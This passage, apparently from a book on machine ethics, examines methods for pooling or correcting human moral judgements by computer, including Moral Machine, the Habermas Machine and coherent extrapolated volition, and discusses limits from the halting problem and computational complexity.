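Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a pooling machine for self-driving cars. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. The groups varied in 22 features, including whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types of character, such as a pregnant woman, a male executive or a dog. The dataset contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The method has four steps:

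1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a weight for each feature from those choices. A person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, plus some random noise because people don't always choose consistently.
3. Average the weights across everyone to get a single model of society.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score the available outcomes with the averaged weights and pick the highest.

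People who study voting disagree about which voting rule is best, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for their averaged model, all the common rules would accept the outcome with the highest score. That makes the last step very fast, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the averaging in step 3 has already combined the voters' preferences before any rule applies.

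People who choose very consistently also have more influence on the average, because this model gives them larger weights than people who waver. For example, two voters might each lean towards outcome A by 1 point, which means each would pick it about 84% of the time, while a third leans towards B by 3 points and would nearly always pick it. The average leans towards B, although A would win a majority vote among the three about 71% of the time. The question of whose scale to use, which Harsanyi's theorem left open, also arises here.

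In practice this may rarely matter. The researchers compared the averaged model's choices with the result of a vote among the models of individual voters in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These percentages measure only how well the averaged model reproduces that vote, not whether the individual models match the real voters or whether the voters were right.

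There is some reason to doubt the models of individual voters, because the average person had answered only about 14 dilemmas. In simulations with 20 invented voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that many visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of the resulting noise averages out. They also quote an earlier suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that pooling people's judgements could produce a system morally better than any individual, for example because it cancels out idiosyncratic mistakes.

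Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most people share. If most visitors give a little extra weight to executives, the average will too, and adding another million visitors won't change that. The visitors also couldn't consider anything the website left out. It didn't show how probable or severe the injuries were, and a decent driver would care about that far more than about anyone's profession.

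Some of the researchers have since helped apply the method to food donations in Pittsburgh, where the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a charity. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. This seems a much better use of the idea, because these people know the work and are affected by the results.

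### Agreement by machine

These voters could not reply to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that lets people respond to the pooled result. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

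People in the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to run a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements for a final vote.

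In one experiment, a member of each of 75 groups wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, with training and the promise of a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. However, these human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism. In other experiments with the machine, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points. In the first of these, the proportion of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions, without a mediator.

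Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than away from it.

For a believer in moral truth, the most interesting result comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. These shared shifts don't show that the groups were converging on better answers, because the groups all used the same machine mediator and came from the same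 country, so they weren't independent in Condorcet's sense. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts, but other common causes remain possible. They also warn that, because the machine doesn't check facts, ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes where they disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) similarly describes "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as a mediator, but it makes the agreement much weaker evidence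 about what is right. For example, a statement that both sides of an abortion debate can sign is unlikely to settle whether abortion is wrong.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and answering everyone else takes more attention than most people have. This would allow far larger groups to deliberate. However, any change of mind would then happen in a model of the person rather than in the person.

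### Correcting the judges

If errors are shared, a machine has to remove them before it pools anything. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe how this might work for kidney transplants. A surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. and having a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney of someone who had just died in a car crash. He was groggy, he had no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. They want a machine that predicts what he would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. (These are the traits of an ideal observer, an imagined judge whose verdicts serve as a standard.)

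First, they ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They tidy the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants. In preliminary surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People were divided about criminal records and the number of children or elderly dependents.

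Next, the researchers find out how much each feature matters to each person. People are bad at reporting this directly, so the researchers show them pairs of patients in which the features conflict. One patient might have waited longer, while the other has young children. Participants choose who gets the kidney or flip a coin, which suggests that they see no important difference. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers can't ask about all of them. Instead, a learning algorithm finds the model that best predicts each person's choices.

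Up to this point the method resembles the one Noothigattu and colleagues used. The new part is the correction, which treats each kind of error differently:

- For ignorance, the researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. If people who learn what dialysis is like give more weight to time on the waiting list, the machine can make the same adjustment for those who never learned it.
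- For confusion, they vary how many features or patients people have to consider at once. If someone gives a feature great weight when there are nine to consider but not when there are three, the weight may come from being overwhelmed.
- For bias, they hide the features that people agree should not count. Other information can stand in for these, as a postcode can for race, so the researchers also compare how often otherwise similar patients of different races get the kidney, and correct for any gap that remains.

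Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all of these corrections. They call the general method "artificial improved democracy" and claim only that its verdicts are evidence of what is right, not that they are true by definition. The surgeon would still decide. If the machine's verdict differed from his, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to consult the ethics committee if there was time.

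One worry is that whoever corrects the judgements will quietly add their own values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they only hold people to standards those people already accept. Nearly everybody criticises other people's moral judgements as ignorant or biased, so nearly everybody agrees that ignorance and bias are faults.

This works well for plain factual mistakes. A surgeon who gives the kidney to a patient because he misread her chart will welcome the correction. But it works less well when someone has to choose which facts to supply. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg were inspired by US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it, and they cite a 1976 study in support. But a researcher could tell people about prisoners whom courts wrongly sentenced to death, or about what murderers did to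 their victims. Both kinds of information are true, and most people would call both relevant, but they probably push opinion in opposite directions.

Confusion is even harder to identify. Someone who gives more weight to a patient's children when she also sees his criminal record might be confused, or she might think, as particularists do, that the two features affect each other. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these are hard to tell apart. A researcher who decides that she was confused is also making a moral judgement.

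The machine ignores race because the people surveyed agreed that it should. In a society where most people thought race should count, the survey results would include it among the relevant features, and the machine would use it. Researchers would be right to remove it, but they would then no longer be relying on standards that the participants accept. So the method can correct people who fall short of their own values, but it can correct the values themselves only if somebody brings in better ones or the participants' values conflict with one another.

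### Making judgements cohere

John Rawls hoped that such conflicts could drive moral progress. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he set out a way of testing moral principles that he compared to the way scientists test hypotheses. It goes roughly like this:

1. Pick out competent judges by traits that don't depend on their moral views, such as normal intelligence, knowledge of the world, willingness to reconsider, and sympathy with other people's interests.
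2. Collect their considered judgements. These concern real conflicts of interest, and the judge has looked into the facts, has nothing to gain, feels certain, and isn't consciously applying a principle.
3. Look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts.
4. Test the principles on hard cases. They gain support if competent judges come to accept them after open discussion, and especially if judges who see a conflict between a principle and one of their verdicts decide to give up the verdict.

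Despite its name, this isn't a decision procedure that a computer could follow, because it doesn't specify when a judge should give up a verdict and when she should reject the principle. Rawls called the end state of this back-and-forth "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun made the back-and-forth exact enough to run on a computer in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model contains a set of sentences, the logical relations between them, a person's current commitments, and a theory, which is a set of principles. It scores each combination of commitments and theory with a weighted sum of three measures: how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is (whether a few principles imply a lot), and how faithful the commitments are to the ones the person started with. The computer picks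 the highest-scoring theory for the current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes.

A toy example shows how the weights affect the result. Suppose you start with three judgements: you may lie to save a falsely accused friend, you must not lie for profit, and you must not lie to spare yourself embarrassment. The theory "never lie" scores 1 for being systematic, the maximum, but only ⅔ for accounting for your judgements, because it fits two of the three. The theory "never lie, except to save someone from a false accusation" fits all three and scores 1 for that, but suppose it scores only ½ for being systematic. If the two scores count equally, "never lie" wins by 1⅔ to 1½, and you give up your judgement about the friend to fit the theory, unless faithfulness to your starting judgements counts for a lot. If accounting for judgements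 counts twice as much as being systematic, the second theory wins by 2½ to 2⅓, and you keep the judgement that you may lie for your friend.

So Kant and Constant could run the same program on the same starting judgements and still disagree, if they set the weights differently. Knowing that they disagreed about the weights would at least be progress. But the program can't choose the weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend a setting except by looking at the verdicts it leads to.

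*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes something similar for whole societies. Researchers would compare moral principles, written as code or formulas, with statistics about the moral intuitions of experts and representative samples of the public, and look for conflicts. For example, an algorithm might give kidneys to the patients in the best general health. Testing might show that the algorithm disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses, and that people find this unfair. The researchers would then revise the principle and test it again.

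Awad and colleagues say that when a principle and an intuition conflict, people have to abandon or modify one of them "upon collective reflection". That is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest step, resolving the conflict, outside the computation, as Rawls did.

An older objection to the whole approach comes from Richard Brandt, who argued that making moral beliefs fit together gives us no reason to accept them unless some of them were credible to begin with. A slaveholder with a consistent theory of natural inferiority could be in equilibrium. Defenders can reply that he would have to ignore a great deal, including what the people he enslaved could tell him, and that his theory depends on false claims about them. This is a good reply, but it relies on new facts and new judges, and making his existing judgements more coherent might only have made him more confident.

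### Whose judgements, and with what authority?

All of these methods require someone to decide whose judgements to include. Moral Machine used those of anyone who visited its website, while Rawls wanted those of competent judges. Awad and colleagues want to include both experts and the public, and give an example in which the two conflict: a German commission on self-driving cars prohibited using the victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys have found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest several responses, such as informing the public better or predicting what it would think under ideal conditions, but they treat the question of who should decide as largely beyond the scope of their article.

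There are two separate reasons to listen to a majority. It may be right, which depends on the competence and independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg appeal to both when they note that experts sometimes learn from the public, and that the public pays for public hospitals. The second reason can give a majority political authority even on questions where it is probably mistaken, but it doesn't make the majority a moral authority. The political authority is also limited, because patients denied a kidney by a popular prejudice had a right to fair treatment whatever the survey found.

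Defenders of pooling mostly argue only that the alternatives are worse. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, points out that we have precise and widely accepted frameworks for logic, probability and strategy, but none for moral reasoning, and probably won't find one soon. But a computer that matches kidney donors with patients has to trade off moral considerations, because there are exponentially many possible matchings, too many for a committee to review. It needs some set of weights, and weights learned from people seem better than ones a programmer made up. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly see their system as a fallback for cases that the law and technical precautions don't settle, and they would like to add ethical principles as people agree on them.

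That is a fair defence of using such systems to allocate kidneys. But it shows only that a pooled judgement is a reasonable default, not that the machine reasons about morality better than people do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an extreme form of correcting people's judgements. He wanted to give an AI far more intelligent than people a goal that wouldn't impose its programmers' values on everyone else forever. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those predicted wishes where they agreed.

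In Yudkowsky's simplest example, you want a diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives you box B has overruled your request and done what you wanted. This is the correction for ignorance again, and hardly anyone would object. The correction is harder to accept when the extra knowledge would change what you want rather than where you look for it. Yudkowsky recognised that a person's wishes might contradict each other, that the prediction might branch in many directions, and that it might end so far from her present self that it would horrify her. He wanted the AI to be cautious in such cases, and to need less agreement to hold back than to act.

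Unlike simple pooling, the proposal offers a way to correct the values of a slave-owning society. A machine built to carry out that society's values would have preserved slavery, but one that predicted what its members would want if they had more knowledge and sympathy might have helped to end it. Yudkowsky also included everyone alive in the prediction, partly to give people less reason to fight over who built the machine. Animals and future people would count only if present people were predicted to want them to.

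Nobody knows how to compute such a prediction, and it isn't clear that there is a single right one. A person who hears the case for animal rights before the case for economic growth may end up with different values from someone who hears them in the opposite order, even if both eventually hear everything. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating in the way people would themselves want. But the AI needs some method of extrapolation to find out which way that is, and each of two different methods could predict that people would endorse it.

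If people's predicted wishes still conflicted, the AI could do very little unless it combined them using something like Harsanyi's weighted sum, and somebody would again have to choose the weights. If the wishes agreed, the agreement would be impressive only if the method hadn't produced it. If the AI used one procedure to determine what counts as knowing more and being a better person, and applied it to eight billion people, that procedure would be a common cause of all their answers. A mistake in it would affect everyone's answers at once, and the resulting agreement would look just like convergence on the truth.

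## What no procedure can decide, and what takes too long

Nobody knows how to compute what humanity would want if people knew more, but somebody might still find a way. Mathematicians have proved that no method exists for answering some other questions. Alan Turing gave the best-known proof in 1936, for the halting problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input.

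To prove this, suppose someone has written a program called Forecast that always correctly predicts whether a given program will stop on a given input. We could use it to build another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Forecast to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Forecast predicts that it would stop, Contrary loops forever, and if Forecast predicts that it would run forever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Forecast predicts, so Forecast can't always be right.

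### The suspect switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn this result into a moral problem. They start from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will hit someone else. Either choice harms somebody. Their next two cases have a right choice, but you can't recognise it. A villain is reaching for the switch, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In one case she is about to change her mind, and in the other the switch has rusted solid, but you don't know this.

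In the last case, the villain, who seems to have reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch and hands over all of its code, so nothing is hidden. A robot has to detain her until it determines whether any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. If the software is harmless, the robot should release her and let her install it. Otherwise, it should keep her in custody.

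The code determines which choice is right, but no robot can choose correctly for all possible software. For any program B, we can write switch software that, when it receives a signal of length n, runs the first n steps of B and sends the train towards the workers only if B stops within those steps. The software responds to every signal fairly quickly, so the robot doesn't have to worry about endless loops. But there is a fatal signal if, and only if, B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise malicious switch software could therefore solve the halting problem.

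The robot can test longer and longer signals, and it will eventually find a fatal one if the software is malicious. But if the software is harmless, the robot will keep testing forever, and an innocent engineer will never get out.

### Every robot fails somewhere

The theorem implies that for every robot there is some software it can't judge correctly. No single program is beyond every robot, though, because a robot that always answers "harmless" is right about all the harmless programs and one that always answers "malicious" is right about the rest. There are also reliable tests for many kinds of program, such as those without open-ended loops. Englert and colleagues accept this, and add that it is hard to define what share of cases a robot could get right, since there are infinitely many programs and the share depends on how one encodes them.

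A real switch also has limited memory, so it can be in only a limited number of states. A robot with enough time could check them all. But 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so for real devices the obstacle is usually time rather than undecidability.

Everyone in the example agrees about morality. The robot knows that it should release the engineer if her software is harmless, but it can't always work out whether the software is harmless. A rule for maintaining lifts could have the same problem. So the example shows that a moral principle can be impossible to apply correctly in every case, but only because the principle makes the right act depend on a fact that no program can always discover.

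Other principles avoid the problem. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it is supposed to do. Checking a proof always finishes, even though no program can decide, for every piece of software, whether such a proof exists. The authorities would reject some harmless software because nobody had managed to prove it harmless, but for a railway switch that drawback seems well worth accepting.

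They also worry that a government could dismiss a war crime by one of its robots as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". That excuse would be bad because the theorem only shows that a robot will make some mistake or other (or never answer). A different robot might have avoided that particular mistake.

### A drone that can't make up its mind

Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes much further, arguing from the halting problem that machines which learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents. He imagines a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It is about to bomb some enemy aircraft when people who appear to be civilians gather beside them. The drone now has to work out whether the strike is still consistent with its commitments. It carries on with the strike until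 it reaches a new decision, so if it never stops computing, it will bomb the civilians without having decided to.

Passamonti says that ruling this out would require a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The halting problem shows that no such machine is possible. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

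But the halting problem only rules out a machine that could check every possible drone, and the engineers just need to check theirs. Many of the systems Passamonti has in mind are easy to check in this respect. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then gives its output, so it always stops. A language model that writes out its reasoning could go on indefinitely, but developers can limit how much it writes. And even if nobody could prove that the drone always reaches a decision, it might still do so.

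The civilians in this story die because of the choice of default. The engineers could add a timer that aborts the strike if the drone has no answer after two seconds. However long its moral reasoning might take, the drone would then fall back on the action its designers chose for cases of doubt. It would sometimes abort a strike that it should have carried out. Somebody has to choose the time limit and the default beforehand, and both are moral choices. In the case of the switch, sensible defaults would be to release the engineer after two days if the robot has found nothing, and to leave her software uninstalled until someone proves it safe.

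Passamonti contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he thinks would always decide something. But people also freeze under pressure, and we still regard them as moral agents. Moor had already objected in 1979 that the halting limit "seems to apply to humans as well as to computers". Englert and colleagues make no claim about what a human guard could do. Anyone who thinks people are exempt from the limit would have to explain why they are so bad at telling whether a program will stop. In 1742, Christian Goldbach suggested in effect that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A programmer could write a few lines of code that test even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. For more than 250 years, the best mathematicians couldn't tell whether that program would ever stop.

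### Thirty measures, a billion packages

A council choosing between a few dozen policies doesn't have to worry about the halting problem, because it could in principle look at every option. But this could take far too long. Suppose the council considering a night bus has 30 possible measures. If the measures didn't affect each other, it could make 30 separate judgements and adopt the good ones. But letting bars stay open late might be a bad idea by itself and a good one if there is a night bus to take people home. If any combination could turn out better or worse than its separate measures suggest, the council has to consider 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, packages.

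A councillor who judged one package a second would need 34 years to judge every package that 30 measures allow. A computer that judged a billion a second would need about one second for 30 measures, 13 days for 50, and 37 years for 60, the same as for the official's 60 requests for help. (Stenseke, who uses a salad bar as his example, prints "37 billion years" for 60 ingredients, but that is the time it would take at one check a second.) A faster computer doesn't help much, since a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more measures in the same time. If the order of the measures matters, the number of options is even larger, and ten measures make 9,864,100 ordered plans instead of 1,023 packages.

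Sometimes there is a shortcut. If the 30 measures fall into six groups of five, and measures interact only within their group, the council can find the best choice for each group separately. Each group has 32 possible choices, including adopting nothing, so 192 checks are enough. Computer scientists want to know which problems have shortcuts like this.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" is quick to verify given the right evidence. For example, it may be hard to find out whether any package is worth at least 100, but if a councillor proposes one and there is a quick formula for its value, anyone can check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists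 believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

### Are some moral theories cheaper than others?

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared the time it takes to meet the demands of different ethical positions. He found that hedonism was the least complex, and that consequentialism and deontology were equally complex. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, got a very different result. They asked how hard it is to judge a plan that someone has already written, when every act and every resulting fact comes with a number for how good or bad it is. The table gives their results for five principles, along with the verdicts on pulling the lever in the trolley problem to save five people at the cost of one, and on pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley:

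| Principle | What has to be true of the plan | Difficulty of checking | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No step is bad in itself | Polynomial time | Yes | No |
| Do no harm | Leaving out steps would not have prevented any of the final harms | co-NP-complete | No | No |
| Double effect | Several conditions, including that no harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
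| Utilitarianism | No other possible plan ends better | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
| Asimov's first law of robotics | No other possible plan would have prevented any of the final harms | PSPACE-complete | No | No |

A *co-NP-complete* problem is about as hard as the hardest problems in NP, but its "no" answers, rather than its "yes" answers, are quick to verify. *PSPACE-complete* problems are probably harder. A computer can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, but may need an enormous amount of time.

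The do-no-harm principle is surprisingly difficult to check because steps can have effects in combination that they don't have separately. In an example that Lindner and colleagues use for the similar problem of identifying means, someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if you take away either light, but not if you take away both. To be sure that no omission would have prevented a harm, a machine may have to consider every set of steps, and a plan with 30 steps has more than a billion of them.

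Deontology takes little computation in this model because somebody has already labelled acts such as pushing people off bridges as bad. Kant's universal law test is meant to determine which acts are bad, and the table leaves out the computation this requires. The model also supplies the values for utilitarianism, but a utilitarian check still has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done.

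Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that Reynolds found both consequentialism and deontology to need exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with the 2020 journal version of Lindner's work, which again found deontology easy and utilitarianism PSPACE-complete. They take the conflict as a sign that the subject is poorly understood. The results probably also depend on how the theories are formalised, so a different formalisation could change the ranking.

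Stenseke and Balkenius ran an experiment with three simple programs. Each program made 300 decisions across ten recurring kinds of situation. Every available act had a fixed value between −40 and +40, which the program could discover only by performing the act. One program tried every act and then compared all the values each time it had to decide. Another settled for the first act it found with a positive value, which was much faster but gave worse results. The third tried every act once and then saved the best one for each kind of situation as a rule. It did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

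This illustrates why a consequentialist might live by rules. But the situations never changed, so a rule that was right once stayed right. The programs also learned which acts were terrible by performing them, which a machine in a hospital can't do.

### Predicting, proving and learning

Stenseke analysed a much wider range of problems, drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most of them were intractable. Some of the difficulty comes from predicting what will happen, which the examples of packages and plans above treated as already known. Programmers often represent causes and effects as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Calculating the probability of an event in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to within a fixed margin. The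 calculation is fast if the events form a simple chain, so a designer can always simplify the network until the calculation is feasible, but she may leave out an important cause.

Rules can be hard to apply too. A machine has to work out which cases a general rule covers and what its words mean, and sometimes the right act depends on how other people will respond to it. Proving what follows from the rules is also hard. No procedure can determine, for every statement in ordinary logic with "all" and "some", whether it is provable. Even standard deontic logic without those words is PSPACE-complete. A robot that acts only when it can prove that an act is permissible might therefore search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, so it would need a timer, as the drone does.

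A machine that learns from cases avoids some of this work, but it needs enough examples. Suppose it describes each case by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether someone broke a promise. Suppose also that the wrong acts are those that fit a single pattern, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such patterns, and the machine looks for one that fits all its examples.

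Although there are more than a million possible cases, 500 random examples are enough for the machine to find a pattern that is probably right at least 95% of the time. A pattern that misjudges more than 5% of cases has at most a 0.95 chance of fitting one random example, and at most a 0.95⁵⁰⁰ chance of fitting all 500. Multiplying that by the 3.5 billion possible patterns gives less than 0.03, so there is less than a 3% chance that any pattern this bad fits every example.

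But it depends on the truth being a simple pattern. If the verdict could depend on the features in any way at all, the machine could learn nothing from the examples about cases it hadn't seen. It would have to see about nine-tenths of the 1,048,576 possible cases to get its error rate down to 5%, because it could only guess about the others. A particularist who thinks that any feature can count for an act in one context and against it in another should expect learning to be nearly this hard, for people as well as machines. Since people do learn to make moral judgements from far fewer than a million cases, either morality has a good deal of structure or those judgements are less reliable than people think.

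The calculation also assumes that the examples are labeled correctly and that future cases come from the same source. Delphi was trained on 1.7 million examples and still gave terrible answers to unfamiliar questions. Even with enough examples, a machine may not find the rule in a reasonable time, because finding a rule that fits the examples can be NP-hard if the rule consists of several alternative patterns.

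### Perfect machines and good ones

Stenseke firmly concludes from this that perfect moral machines are impossible. If a perfect machine is one that finds the best answer to every moral problem in a reasonable time, he is almost certainly right, because P probably doesn't equal NP. But the same reasoning rules out perfect moral people, so we can't use it to decide whether a machine could do better than we do.

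The conclusion also depends on worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many of the instances people meet may be easy. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard. Nobody knows whether real moral problems are mostly like the 30 measures that fall into six groups or like the 30 that all interact. Complexity theory can't settle this, because the answer depends on which moral problems people actually face.

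The conclusion depends just as much on asking for the best answer, when a good one might do. Suppose a health service can build 10 clinics and has 60 possible sites. There are about 75 billion ways to choose the sites, and finding the one that reaches the most people is NP-hard. But a simpler method is to build the first clinic where it reaches the most people, the next where it reaches the most people the first one missed, and so on. That takes 555 checks, and mathematicians have proved that the result always reaches at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice. In practice it usually does much better.

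An *approximation* like this trades some of the value for speed. In the worst case, the health service would miss more than a third of the people it could have reached, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Some problems, such as prediction in Bayesian networks, don't in general allow even a fast approximation with a limit on how much is lost.

Approximation also suits some moral theories better than others. A package of measures that closes a factory could score 100, and an entirely different one that evicts a village could score 99. A utilitarian wouldn't much mind which one the computer finds, because they are nearly equally good. Someone who thinks the villagers have a right to stay would consider the second package wrong, however close its score. To respect that right, the computer has to rule out evictions first and then approximate among the remaining packages. This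 works well if it is easy to tell which packages violate someone's rights.

### Ought implies can

A moral theory may be too demanding if nobody can solve the problems it sets. Stenseke applies complexity results to human morality as well as to machines. His Moral Tractability Thesis rests on the idea that human moral thinking must be tractable too, because brains have limited time and memory. If so, psychologists can reject any account of moral judgement on which people routinely find the best of a billion options, but they should be careful not to reject accounts on which people solve only small or well-structured versions of a hard problem.

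The idea matters to philosophers because of the principle that *ought implies can*, usually credited to Kant. You can't have a duty to rescue someone from a burning building if you have no way in. By the same reasoning, it seems the council can't have a duty to find the best of 2⁶⁰ packages by Thursday. A theory that always requires people to find the best option would then be false.

Utilitarians usually reply that their theory is about what makes an act right, not how to make decisions. On this view, the council ought to adopt the best package whether or not it can identify it. This reply relies on a weak sense of "can". The council can adopt the best package in the sense that nothing prevents it from voting for those measures, just as you can open a safe without knowing the combination because you can turn the dial to any number.

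This saves the theory as a standard for judging acts, but it would be absurd to blame the councillors for failing to find one package in a billion billion, and they still need to know what to do on Thursday. So the principle is more convincing as a constraint on advice and blame than as a refutation of the theory. Utilitarians can accept that constraint, and many do when they recommend living by rules.

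What someone can do also depends on their equipment. A councillor working by hand has no duty to compare a billion packages. If someone has specified how to value the packages, though, a computer can compare them in a second, and a council that has one could no longer excuse a bad choice by saying there were too many to check.

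## Does greater rationality make a better moral reasoner?

Having too many options to compare is only one cause of bad moral judgement, and some philosophers think machines could remove most of the others too. A head teacher might have ten minutes on a Friday afternoon to decide whether to expel a boy for hitting a classmate. She doesn't know that the classmate had bullied him for months, and the classmate's mother is a friend of hers. She has also forgotten that last term she only gave another pupil a warning for the same thing. If she expels the boy, these facts are enough to explain what went wrong, without a theory of ethics.

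The argument for machines generalises from cases like this:

1. People's moral mistakes come largely from ignorance, partiality, inconsistency and haste.
2. A machine could have less of each of these faults than people do.
3. A judge who has less of them, and is no worse in other ways, makes fewer moral mistakes.
4. So a machine could judge moral questions better than people do.

Premise 2 is plausible. A computer can read every pupil's record in seconds, and it has no friends among the parents. It could still be partial if it learned from partial people, as Delphi did, and researchers have measured such biases in language models. But the machine only has to be less partial than the head teacher, and engineers can work on reducing its biases. Most of the disagreement is about whether premise 1 leaves out other sources of moral error, and whether a machine would be "no worse in other ways".

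### Judges without human faults

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described a judge who has none of these faults. He argued that calling an act wrong means, roughly, that any *ideal observer* would disapprove of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly, so she knows what expulsion would feel like to the boy as well as what it would do to his exam results. She is disinterested, meaning she has no stake in the outcome and no favourites, and dispassionate, meaning she feels no jealousy or hatred towards particular people. She is also consistent, and otherwise a normal human being.

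If Firth is right, premise 3 is very plausible, because anyone who loses these faults becomes more like the judge whose reactions define right and wrong. But someone could know every fact, have no favourites and never contradict herself, and still not mind that the boy is suffering. Firth's observer minds because she meets his last condition, that she is otherwise normal, and nobody can assume that of a machine. Richard Brandt added that even two normal observers might react differently to the same facts, in which case Firth's standard doesn't settle which reaction is right.

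R. M. Hare's archangel, from *Moral Thinking* (1981), has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He decides each case by imagining himself in the position of everyone affected, with their preferences, and choosing what he could accept in all those positions. Hare thought any archangel would choose whatever best satisfied everyone's preferences overall. He advised people not to imitate the archangel, because we lack the information and tend to find clever arguments for what we already want to do. The head teacher would do better to follow a rule such as "hear both sides before you punish anyone". A machine might need such rules less than she does, but it would still have to compare the strengths of people's preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

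Eric Dietrich wanted to build something like the imaginary judges that Firth and Hare used to explain moral thinking. In *Homo Sapiens 2.0*, he blames evolution for people's tendencies to abuse, racism and other cruelty, and argues that we could build robots with our better traits and without these tendencies. He concludes that we should then let the robots replace us. That doesn't follow even if the robots would behave better than we do, just as a family has no duty to die out when a kinder one moves in next door.

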